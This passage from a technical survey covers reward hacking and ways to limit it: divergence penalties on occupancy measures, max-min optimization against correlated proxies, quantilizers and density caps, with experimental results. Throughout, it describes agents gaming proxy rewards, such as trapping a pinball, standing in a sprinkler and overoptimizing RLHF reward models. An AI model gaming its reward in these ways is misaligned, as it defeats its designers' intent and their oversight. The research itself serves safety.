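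Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of such errors in two open reward models by sampling text and by searching for inputs with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. A language model that produced their highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not guarantee them, and later reward models may differ.

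Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limits on higher-order Rényi divergences keep the expected reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards where KL limits can fail. They tested language models on rewards with added heavy tails and on attacks against the reward model. Compared with KL penalties, higher-order penalties reduced extreme scores and kept the learned reward closer to the reference reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to give low scores where it might otherwise overestimate. A KL penalty greatly improved results with the ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with the pessimistic one. A KL penalty can therefore work well in practice, but its success depends on properties of the reward's errors that the penalty does not ensure.

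### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the chi-squared bound to the gap between a proxy reward $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$. Let $\tilde Z$ and $Z$ be the two rewards rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\tilde Z Z] = r > 0.$$

They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns. Some earlier definitions required the proxy to be within a fixed distance of the true reward everywhere. This definition lets the two differ by any amount in states the base policy never visits, and by a lot in states it rarely visits.

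Ordinary training can produce the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

To get a guarantee, they consider $\tilde Z - rZ$, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. Under the base policy it has mean 0 and variance $1 + r^2 - 2r^2 = 1-r^2$. It plays the part of the hidden cost, since an agent can raise the proxy by increasing this part without doing anything useful. By Cauchy–Schwarz, its expected value under the agent's policy is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives

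$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}\Big).$$

Suppose $r = 0.8$ and an agent improves the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If its chi-squared divergence is 4, the true reward must have risen by at least $(1.5 - 1.2)/0.8 = 0.375$ standard deviations. If the divergence is 9, the lower bound is $-0.375$, so the true reward may have fallen.

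Maximizing the right-hand side is equivalent to maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R] - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The penalty shrinks slowly as the proxy improves. At a correlation of 0.9, $\lambda$ is still 44% of the proxy's standard deviation, and at 0.99 it is 14%.

Copying the base policy makes the bound zero, so a policy that maximizes the bound has at least as much true reward as the base policy, but it might not have more. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards without doing anything the base policy never does, yet no policy makes the bound positive. For each of these correlations, they also construct a problem where maximizing the bound leads to the best policy for the true reward, so the correlation alone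 does not determine which case applies.

### Why penalties on action choices are not enough

RLHF usually penalizes differences between the agent's and the base policy's choices in each state, rather than between their occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no such penalty gives a general guarantee, whether it uses KL divergence, chi-squared divergence or any other f-divergence with continuous f, scaled by any increasing function. For each penalty and each level of correlation between proxy and true reward, they build an MDP where some policy scores better than the base policy on the penalized proxy but earns less true reward.

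The construction relies on a small change in behavior whose effect accumulates. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.5, the base policy leaves a good state with probability 1% per step and then stays in a bad state forever. The true reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and the proxy reverses these values. In two other states the rewards agree, and the agent's choices make no difference there. If the agent instead leaves the good state with probability 2% per step, the share of time it spends there falls from 12.5% to 8.3%, the true reward falls by 0.083, and the proxy rises by the same amount. The average KL divergence between action choices is about 0.0003, so a KL penalty would need a coefficient above 250 to cancel the proxy gain. As the discount factor approaches 1, the necessary coefficient grows without limit.

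A penalty on occupancy measures detects the change. The chi-squared divergence between the state occupancies is 0.028, which gives a penalty of 0.144 under the formula. This exceeds the agent's gain of 0.083.

For a chatbot that writes a single response to each prompt, the divergence between occupancy measures equals the average divergence between action choices, because the prompt does not depend on the model. The impossibility result matters for agents whose earlier actions affect what they encounter later, including language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

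### Estimating the divergence

An agent cannot usually calculate its occupancy measure, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the base policy's. If it is trained perfectly, its output $d(s,a)$ is the logarithm of $\mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)$. Their algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), repeats four steps:

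1. Collect behaviour from both the agent and the base policy.
2. Train the discriminator on it.
3. Estimate the divergence as the agent's average of $e^{d(s,a)} - 1$.
4. Update the agent with an ordinary reinforcement learning method on the reward $\tilde R(s,a) - \lambda e^{d(s,a)}/\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}$, where $\hat\chi^2$ is the estimate.

The exponential can make a few values enormous. To keep training stable, the researchers capped the penalty and discarded the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating the divergence. Raising or lowering the cap tenfold changed the results little, while removing it caused numerical errors. But the largest ratios belong to behaviour that is rare under the base policy, so these adjustments weaken the penalty where a hidden disaster would be most likely.

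### Experiments with the penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, an agent that optimized average speed without a penalty stopped its car on a highway on-ramp so that highway traffic could go faster. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In a diabetes treatment simulation, the proxy emphasized the cost of insulin over the patient's health. For RLHF, they used a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. In a small grid world, the agent watered tomatoes but could stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered.

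The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, action choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
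| Chi-squared, action choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, state occupancy | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL, state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Penalizing occupancy made the largest difference in glucose monitoring. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step makes similar choices, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. Neither penalty on action choices improved on the base policy, even with its best coefficient. The chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy closed most of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

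The evidence for chi-squared over KL divergence is more mixed. KL did better in the pandemic simulation when both were applied to state occupancy. In the tomato world, chi-squared was clearly ahead, but by less than the table shows, because the full results include a coefficient at which KL reached 7.32 with state-action occupancy, compared with 6.86 in the main comparison.

The KL penalty's weakness is clearest in RLHF, where a language model compared the trained models' responses with the base model's. With the chi-squared penalty, the trained model won between 52% and 54% of the comparisons for every seed. With the KL penalty, the median was a similar 51.5%, but one of the five runs won only 12%. The chi-squared penalty also needed less tuning, since five of the nine coefficients tested improved the median true reward, compared with two of nine for KL.

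All of these figures use the best coefficient for each method, chosen using the true reward, which designers would not have in practice. In glucose monitoring, only three of the seven coefficients for chi-squared on state-action occupancy improved on the base policy. The largest of the seven equaled the proxy's standard deviation. The theory implies that with a coefficient this large and any positive correlation, an exact solution of the discounted problem should not fall below the base policy, yet the result was −113.3. The guarantee assumes exact divergences and exact optimization, but the algorithm only approximates both.

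### Optimizing against the worst correlated reward

ORPO maximizes a lower bound that is not always attained. Liu and colleagues instead calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy, then train the agent against it. A geometric argument gives their formula. Any such reward can be written, after rescaling, as $r\tilde Z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,W$, where $W$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary can choose only $W$. Part of the agent's departure from the base policy is in the direction of the proxy, and $W$ cannot exploit that part. If $a = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z]$ is the agent's proxy improvement, the worst true improvement is

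$$r a - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) - a^2}.$$

In the earlier example, with $r=0.8$, $a=1.5$ and a divergence of 4, this gives 0.406 instead of 0.375. Both formulas are positive for exactly those policies where $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The max-min method can therefore lead the agent to choose a different policy, but it cannot certify an improvement that the earlier bound doesn't.

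Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's discriminator received too little training, so it underestimated large ratios. They trained it for longer in their own methods and in a second version of ORPO. The error bound they prove for the estimated ratio shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so reducing the bound tenfold requires 10,000 times as much data.

The next table compares the original ORPO with the max-min method. Worst-case rewards are given in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy, for an assumed correlation between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the environment. The true glucose rewards are in thousands.

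| Environment | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min | True reward: base | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −1.71 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| RLHF | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| Tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

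The max-min method had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, often by a very large margin, but ORPO did better on the environment's true reward in three of them. Liu and colleagues also trained ORPO's discriminator for longer in four environments. This improved ORPO's worst case in all four, and in the tomato environment it gave the best worst case of all, −1.09. But it lowered the true reward in the traffic and tomato environments.

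Every worst case in the table is negative, while a policy that copied the base would score zero. The base policy is therefore better than any of the trained agents by the criterion the max-min method optimizes, but training did not find it. The figures for ORPO are so large because a cost can have a modest standard deviation and still be extreme in a state that the base policy hardly ever visits, the same weakness as in the one-in-a-million disaster.

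The feature-based method, which considers only weighted sums of known features, produced positive worst cases of 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. These guarantee improvement if the estimates are accurate and the true reward fits the assumptions. When the features missing from training were included, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17, which no longer guarantee improvement. The −0.17 was still much better than the general max-min agent's −1.11 in the same test.

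### Behaviour that the base policy never shows

If the agent visits a state-action pair that the base policy never visits, the chi-squared divergence is infinite and the true reward there could be anything. Liu and colleagues exclude trajectories with such pairs from their worst-case figures and separately report how often the agent visits these pairs. In the traffic simulation, ORPO spent 0.038% of its time in unseen pairs, ORPO with more discriminator training spent 0.018%, and both max-min methods spent none. In the tomato world, the shares were 0.025% for ORPO, 0.003% for ORPO with more training, and 0.001% for max-min.

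Whether these small shares matter depends on how bad the unseen behaviour could be. In the tomato world, ORPO with more training has a slightly better worst case on familiar behaviour, but max-min has a smaller share of unseen behaviour. The max-min agent has the better overall worst case only if an unseen pair could be more than about 13,500 standard deviations worse than average. That is implausible for watering tomatoes, but a catastrophe in another setting could be that severe. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the discriminator found no unseen pairs for any method, though Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed them. A density cap forbids such pairs, but a learning agent would need an equally reliable detector to enforce it.

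### Choosing the correlation

The penalty depends on $r$, which nobody knows exactly. Liu and colleagues trained max-min agents with nine values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in four environments. In the traffic environment, only the agents trained with 0.3 and 0.4 earned more true reward than the base policy. In the tomato environment, those trained with values from 0.2 to 0.6 did, while the pandemic and glucose environments needed 0.7 or higher. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low values to excessive caution. But a very cautious agent should score close to the base policy, and with $r = 0.1$ the tomato agent scored 0.13 against the base policy's 5.96. It seems likelier that training failed to find the best policy for the objective.

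The two research groups also report different results for ORPO. In the tomato world with a chi-squared coefficient of 0.05, Laidlaw and colleagues report a true reward of about 8, while Liu and colleagues report 0.46. Because results vary this much between implementations, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one method is better.

Liu and colleagues suggest estimating $r$ by measuring the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour, then using the lower end of a confidence interval. This works for ordinary errors but can miss rare disasters. Suppose a proxy's only flaw is that it ignores a disaster that happens once in a million decisions and lowers the true reward by 100 standard deviations. The true correlation is 0.995, which gives a small but useful penalty. A sample of 10,000 decisions would contain no disaster 99% of the time, and the estimated correlation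 would then be exactly 1 and the penalty zero. The density cap does not depend on any estimate of how well the proxy matches the true reward, so this mistake cannot loosen it.

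## What wider protection costs in performance

A density cap limits harms that nobody has listed, but it also limits harmless actions. The agent therefore often scores lower on its proxy utility than it would in a CMDP that constrains only the listed costs. The gap depends mainly on how often the base policy already does what the designers want.

### The price and its parts

For a fair comparison, both methods should give the same protection on the listed costs. Each budget then has to equal the cost-agnostic bound for its cost, so $d_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c_i]/q$. The price of the wider protection is the difference between the best expected proxy utilities:

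$$\text{price} = \max_{\pi:\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[c_i]\,\le\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c_i]/q\ \text{for all } i} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U]\ -\ \max_{\pi:\ \mu_\pi\,\le\,\mu_{\text{base}}/q} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U].$$

The performance loss is never negative, because every policy within the cap also meets the matched budgets. It is zero exactly when one of the CMDP's optimal policies satisfies the cap. It is large when the proxy utility is highest for behavior that is rare under the base policy and unrestricted by the listed costs.

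In the four-action example, the base policy takes action C 5% of the time and action D 1% of the time. The table shows how the performance loss changes with the list and with $q$. In each row, the budget is $1/q$ times the base policy's rate.

| Allowed multiple, $1/q$ | Quantilizer | CMDP, budget on D | Price | CMDP, budget on C | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 4.06 | 2.52 | 10 | 8.46 |
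| 2 | 2.08 | 4.12 | 2.04 | 10 | 7.92 |
| 5 | 2.90 | 4.30 | 1.40 | 10 | 7.10 |
| 10 | 3.80 | 4.60 | 0.80 | 10 | 6.20 |
| 20 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 0 | 10 | 4.80 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With budgets on both C and D, the wider protection does not reduce performance in the row for 10 or in any row below it. At a multiple of 20, a budget on D alone is enough to avoid any loss, because the cap on C has reached 1 and no longer restricts anything. The wider protection is also weaker at that multiple, since any unlisted harm could grow twentyfold.

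The caps' multipliers show where the price comes from. Let $c^*(s,a)$ be the multiplier on each cap, which is also the worst-case cost function, and let $F(1/q)$ be the best expected proxy utility within the caps. By duality, no policy has an expected value of $U - c^*$ above $F(1/q) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c^*]/q$. Rearranging gives, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - F(1/q) \le \sum_{s,a} c^*(s,a)\Big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \frac{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}{q}\Big).$$

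If $\pi$ is the CMDP's optimal policy, the left side is the performance lost to wider protection. Each term on the right is the amount by which that policy exceeds one cap, multiplied by the performance lost per unit of tightening that cap. The two sides are equal if the CMDP's policy is also a best response to the worst-case cost, as it is in all the examples here.

At $q = 0.1$ the multipliers are 2 for C and 8 for D. The CMDP with a budget on D takes C 90% of the time, which is 0.4 over the cap, so the quantilizer's performance loss relative to it is $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. The CMDP with a budget on C always takes D, which is 0.9 over the cap on D and adds $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$ to the loss. It leaves the allowance of 0.5 for C unused, which subtracts $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, so the total loss is 6.2.

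The same sum applies over time. Suppose the mechanic's employer rewards the agent only for avoiding replacements, and $q$ is 1/2. If replacements are the only listed cost, the agent never replaces anything and the performance loss from wider protection is 0.140. All of this loss comes from the cap on running worn engines, since $(0.818 - 0.450) \times 0.379 \approx 0.140$. If the employer lists running worn engines instead, the loss is zero, although the list still has only one entry.

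A designer can use the multipliers to decide what to investigate. If the designer established that D is harmless and removed its cap, the quantilizer's expected utility would rise from 3.8 to 10. Doing the same for C instead would raise it to 4.6, and doing so for A or B would not change it.

Wider protection lowers proxy utility, but it can lower true utility by less, or even raise it. Suppose that D does hidden harm each time it is chosen and the other actions do none. The quantilizer then has higher true utility than the CMDP with a budget on C if that harm is more than $6.2/0.9 \approx 6.9$.

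### The cap applies to success too

Let $S$ be the set of histories in which the agent succeeds at its task. A history cap limits the total probability of any set of histories, so

$$P_\pi(S) \le \frac{P_{\text{base}}(S)}{q}.$$

Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices, and the base policy gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, about once in a million tries. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ can succeed at most a hundred times as often, or about once in ten thousand tries. A CMDP agent can make all 20 choices correctly every time if its listed costs have nothing to do with success. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the quantilizer's expected reward is then at least 0.9999 lower than the CMDP agent's.

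No algorithm can keep the cost-agnostic guarantee and succeed more than $1/q$ times as often as the base policy. Suppose a policy did, and let the cost be 1 when the agent succeeds and 0 when it fails. The policy's expected cost would then be more than $1/q$ times the base policy's, which violates the bound. This is true however the agent chose its policy, so the limit applies equally to a quantilizer, a CMDP with a full list of caps, and an agent trained against an adversary.

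A hidden harm could occur in exactly the histories where the agent succeeds, for instance if the only way to finish the task is a shortcut that injures someone. A guarantee that assumes nothing about costs has to cover this case, and it can do so only by limiting the agent's success.

Protection against additive costs alone can be much cheaper. If the state records whether all the choices so far were correct, reaching the final state is an additive cost and the limit on success is the same. If the state records only how many choices the agent has made, an occupancy cap with $q = 1/2$ lets the agent make every choice correctly. However, as with Taylor's share-trading AI, the same cap would also let it produce a harmful sequence every time. (In Taylor's two number games, quantilizing separately raised the average total only modestly.)

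Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their base distribution is uniform over the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designers' preferences. The agent maximizes $\lambda$ times its proxy value minus the KL divergence from this base. If the base policies sometimes differ in how well they perform, some proxy and some $\lambda$ give higher expected true performance than the base, however few bits the designers communicate.

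The theorem does not specify the size of the improvement, which the limit on success restricts. The agent's solution multiplies each base policy's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda v}$, where $v$ is the policy's proxy value. If the proxy values span a range $R$, no policy becomes more than $e^{\lambda R}$ times as likely, so the agent satisfies a density cap with $q = e^{-\lambda R}$. An uninformed base rarely accomplishes anything difficult, so under a tight cap the agent rarely will either. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining an agent limits its potential value, and leave open how to reduce the risk without this loss.

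### Is a useful quantilizer a dangerous one?

The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer gains power only by becoming more dangerous. The quantilizer's base is a language model trained on human writing and prompted to describe how a good person would do a task. A single sample is about as capable as a random good person, who is unlikely to take over the world but also unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. The best of many samples is more capable but less typical of the base, and the model may have produced it by imitating a more brilliant biologist than any now alive, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

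The limit on success makes this objection precise. A policy that succeeds $f$ times as often as the base policy also multiplies some possible cost by at least $f$, namely any harm that occurs only when the agent succeeds. Suppose the base policy succeeds with probability $p$ and causes a disaster with probability $h$. For the agent to succeed with probability $s$, $1/q$ must be at least $s/p$, and the bound then allows a disaster with probability $sh/p$. To succeed half the time at the 20-choice task, the agent needs $1/q$ to be at least 524,288. A disaster that the base policy causes once in a million tries could then also happen about half the time.

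So the danger depends on $h/p$, the base policy's rate of disasters relative to its rate of success. If the disaster had a base probability of one in a trillion, the same agent would cause it at most about once in two million tries. The objection is therefore strong when the base policy almost never succeeds at the task, and weaker when success is common and disaster is very rare. But no realistic record of behaviour could confirm that $h$ is as low as one in a trillion.

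*Quantilizers and Generative Models* also criticizes the amount of computation quantilizing requires. Finding an action in the top fraction $q$ by sampling takes about $1/q$ draws and provides $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of selection, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. A hundred draws provide 6.6 bits, but the 20-choice task needs 20 bits. Each additional bit doubles both the number of draws and the permitted harm. The post expresses doubt that sampling can compete with training a larger model for longer.

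Google DeepMind takes a similar view in its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It expects quantilizing to reduce performance significantly because the method restricts an agent's planning and execution uniformly, and it does not expect the benefits to justify the loss. It is more hopeful about training that rewards an agent for steps an overseer approves of, and not for later outcomes. This training also reduces performance, but researchers have tried it on language-model agents, whereas most related methods remain untested in frontier systems.

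The word "uniformly" is misleading because the same cap can reduce performance much more in one task than in another. A tenfold cap ruins performance on the 20-choice task but doesn't reduce it at all in the four-action example if the designers would have put matched budgets on C and D anyway. The verdict is more convincing for the ambitious tasks that make advanced AI attractive, since people rarely or never succeed at those.

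One reply to the objection is to start from a better base policy. In the 20-choice task, small gains on each choice multiply.

| Base policy's accuracy per choice | Base policy's success | Highest success at $q = 0.01$ | Multiple needed to succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 524,288 |
| 75% | 0.32% | 32% | 158 |
| 90% | 12% | 100% | 4.1 |

With an accuracy of 75%, an agent that succeeds half the time could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most about one in 6,300. This bound assumes that the better base policy is no more dangerous than the old one, which designers would have to establish separately. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that prompting the language model to imitate an extremely capable person also makes harmful plans more likely. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from.

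A commenter on the post suggests improving the base gradually, by training the model on its own outputs so that its typical performance rises. Suppose each round keeps the best tenth of the outputs and the model learns to imitate them perfectly. After three rounds, it samples from the best thousandth of the original base. This saves computation, because each round needs about ten draws per example instead of a thousand. But the bound relative to the original base is still a factor of 1,000, the same as selecting all at once. The gradual method is safer only if people check the model's behaviour between rounds and discard what they find harmful. The post's author was not reassured, since a continuous path could lead from an ordinary human to a dangerous model.

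Another commenter replies that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than agents built in other ways, not safer than the generative model, when the base is safe and the task needs little filtering. This defence is reasonable, but it means accepting that quantilizers are unsuitable for tasks that need a lot of filtering.

The designers can also rule out some costs. If they certify every successful history as harmless, the agent can succeed every time while the caps still apply to everything else. That is a strong assumption. A weaker one is that harm is no more common among the base policy's successes than among all its attempts. An agent that samples from those successes, in the proportions in which the base policy produces them, then causes no more expected harm than the base policy, even if it succeeds a million times as often. The weaker assumption doesn't limit the harm from an agent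 that always succeeds in the way it prefers, because that way may be unusually harmful.

MIRI mentions a related idea of Taylor's called targeted impact, in which the quantilizer must have little impact only within a domain the designers specify. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says it is unclear how the resulting algorithm differs from ordinary quantilizing. If the designers drop the caps outside the chosen domain, the algorithm does differ and can earn more, but it has no protection against unlisted harms outside that domain.

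### Carey's experiments

In 2019 Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy utility that an ordinary learning agent could exploit.

| Environment | Proxy utility | True performance | Demonstrations | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
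| Hopper | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Bounced the ball between two bumpers indefinitely |

Carey played the Mountain Car games himself, played the Hopper games with a student volunteer, and took the pinball games from a public dataset of human play. To build each quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by proxy utility and trained a neural network to imitate the best fraction $q$. He gives values of $q$ from 0.125 to 0.5 when describing the method, but reports results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. For comparison, he trained one network on all the demonstrations and one reinforcement learning agent on the proxy.

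The quantilizers had higher true performance than the optimizers in all three environments. Plain imitation is a more demanding comparison because it is already safe, and only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat it. The larger values of $q$ made little difference in Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

These results are nearly the reverse of what the theory would suggest. Of the three environments, only Video Pinball meets the conditions for the guarantee, because the hidden part of its reward is never positive. Yet the quantilizers there gained nothing over imitation, and did not even score reliably higher on the proxy as $q$ fell. Carey notes that a real quantilizer can only approximate the best fraction of the base distribution from a sample, and the sample sizes make this a plausible explanation. The best 1% of the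 pinball demonstrations is about four games, which is very little for training a deep network, while the best 1% in Hopper is about 38 episodes.

The experiments therefore give some evidence that quantilizing avoids the worst exploitation of a proxy, but little that it is more useful than imitation. They test a small learning system with few demonstrations, so they do not show how much an exact quantilizer would gain.

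### Newer tests

Later experiments mostly use methods related to the quantilizer, especially best-of-$N$ sampling. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot's control model generates candidate actions, and one is selected using learned scores for safety and task progress. As $N$ grows, the selected action is increasingly one whose score overstates its quality. The researchers therefore tried a softer rule with 75 candidates, which spreads the probability over several high-scoring ones. The unsteered model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain.

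This is a clearer improvement over the base policy than Carey found in two of his three environments. The limit on success was not an obstacle, because a base policy that succeeds 43.8% of the time could succeed every time with a multiple of only 2.3. Errors in the scores probably mattered more.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how true reward changes as selection gets stronger. True reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, the paper calls the peak the hacking threshold. Beyond it, further selection distorts the model's output without any gain in true reward, so a designer who tightens the cap back to the threshold loses only proxy utility. Since the curve has at most one turning point, the threshold is fairly easy to search for, but the search requires a way to measure true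 reward.

Improving the scores may help more than softening the selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* compared its method, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses, with sampling rules that limit how strongly the agent selects, including one based on chi-squared divergence. With up to 512 samples from a small language model, lowering the scores reduced reward hacking more than the sampling rules did. Combining the two gave about the same stability as lowering the scores alone. However, these tests measured average quality, and a scoring method that works well on average can still miss the rare, severe harms that the cap is meant to limit.

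*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a less favourable result. In four small grid worlds, the researchers trained a safe policy, a policy that hacked the observed reward, and an "oracle" policy that pursued the true reward. They then asked whether any penalty on departing from the safe policy's occupancy measure would rank the oracle above the other two. If the penalty is too weak, the hacking policy ranks first, and if it is too strong, the safe policy ranks first.

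A suitable penalty exists only if the oracle earns more observed reward per unit of divergence than the hack does. When the penalty was on the square root of chi-squared divergence and policies favoured actions in proportion to their estimated value, a suitable penalty existed for all ten training runs in one grid world and for none in the other three. When policies usually took the action that looked best and sometimes a random one, a suitable penalty existed for 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs in the four worlds.

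The test only ranks three policies and does not train an agent on the penalized objective, so it doesn't show what such an agent would learn. A density cap can also favor hacking over improvement. An agent may stay within the cap by choosing at random, once at the start, between the safe policy and the hack. If the hack earns enough observed reward, this mixture earns more observed reward than the oracle. The harm is then within the bound, but the agent has used the deviation the cap allows to hack instead of to improve.

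### A cap combined with a tight budget

Designers who know about one harm and worry about others don't have to choose between the two methods. The caps and the budgets are all linear in the occupancy measure, so a single linear programme can include both:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

subject to the flow equations and

$$0 \le \mu(s,a) \le \frac{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}{q} \ \text{ for every pair}, \qquad \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c_i(s,a) \le d_i \ \text{ for every listed cost}.$$

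Each listed cost then stays within the lower of its budget and the cost-agnostic bound, and every other additive cost stays within the cost-agnostic bound.

Suppose the designers of the four-action agent learn that D is dangerous and allow it at most 2% of the time. The table compares four ways of enforcing this cap or the tenfold limit.

| Constraints | A | B | C | D | Expected utility | Largest multiple of a base rate |
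|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0.02 on D | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.12 | 19.6 |
| Cap, $q = 0.1$ | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3.80 | 10 |
| Cap, $q = 0.1$, and budget of 0.02 on D | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 3.16 | 10 |
| Cap, $q = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.08 | 2 |

Adding the budget to the cap lowers the expected utility from 3.8 to 3.16 and keeps the tenfold limit on everything else. The loss is $0.08 \times 8 = 0.64$ because C is already at its cap, so the probability taken from D has to go to B. Without a budget, the designers would have to raise $q$ to 0.5 to hold D to 2%. That would make the caps on A, B and C five times as tight as they wanted and reduce the expected utility to 2.08.

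Like an ordinary CMDP, the combined programme can also hold a known harm below its rate under the base policy. With a budget of 0.001 on D, a tenth of the base rate, the expected utility is 3.008.

However, tight budgets can conflict with the caps. If the mechanic's employer limits replacements to 0.1, the agent has to run worn engines at least 55% of the time, but the cap at $q = 1/2$ allows only 45%, so no policy satisfies both. The employer must either raise the replacement budget to at least 0.140 or lower $q$ to about 0.41, which lets every unlisted harm grow to almost 2.5 times the mechanic's level.

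De Cooman and Suykens also write the programme with lower limits on how often the agent takes each action, which can protect benefits that nobody listed. If the agent takes every action at least half as often as the base policy does, it keeps at least half of each of the base policy's non-negative benefits, by the same proof as for costs. In the four-action example, adding these lower limits to the tenfold cap reduces the expected utility from 3.8 to 3.34, and adding the budget of 0.02 on D reduces it further to 2.84. The lower limit on D is 0.005, so the agent could not meet a budget of 0.001 unless the designers exempted D from the lower limits.
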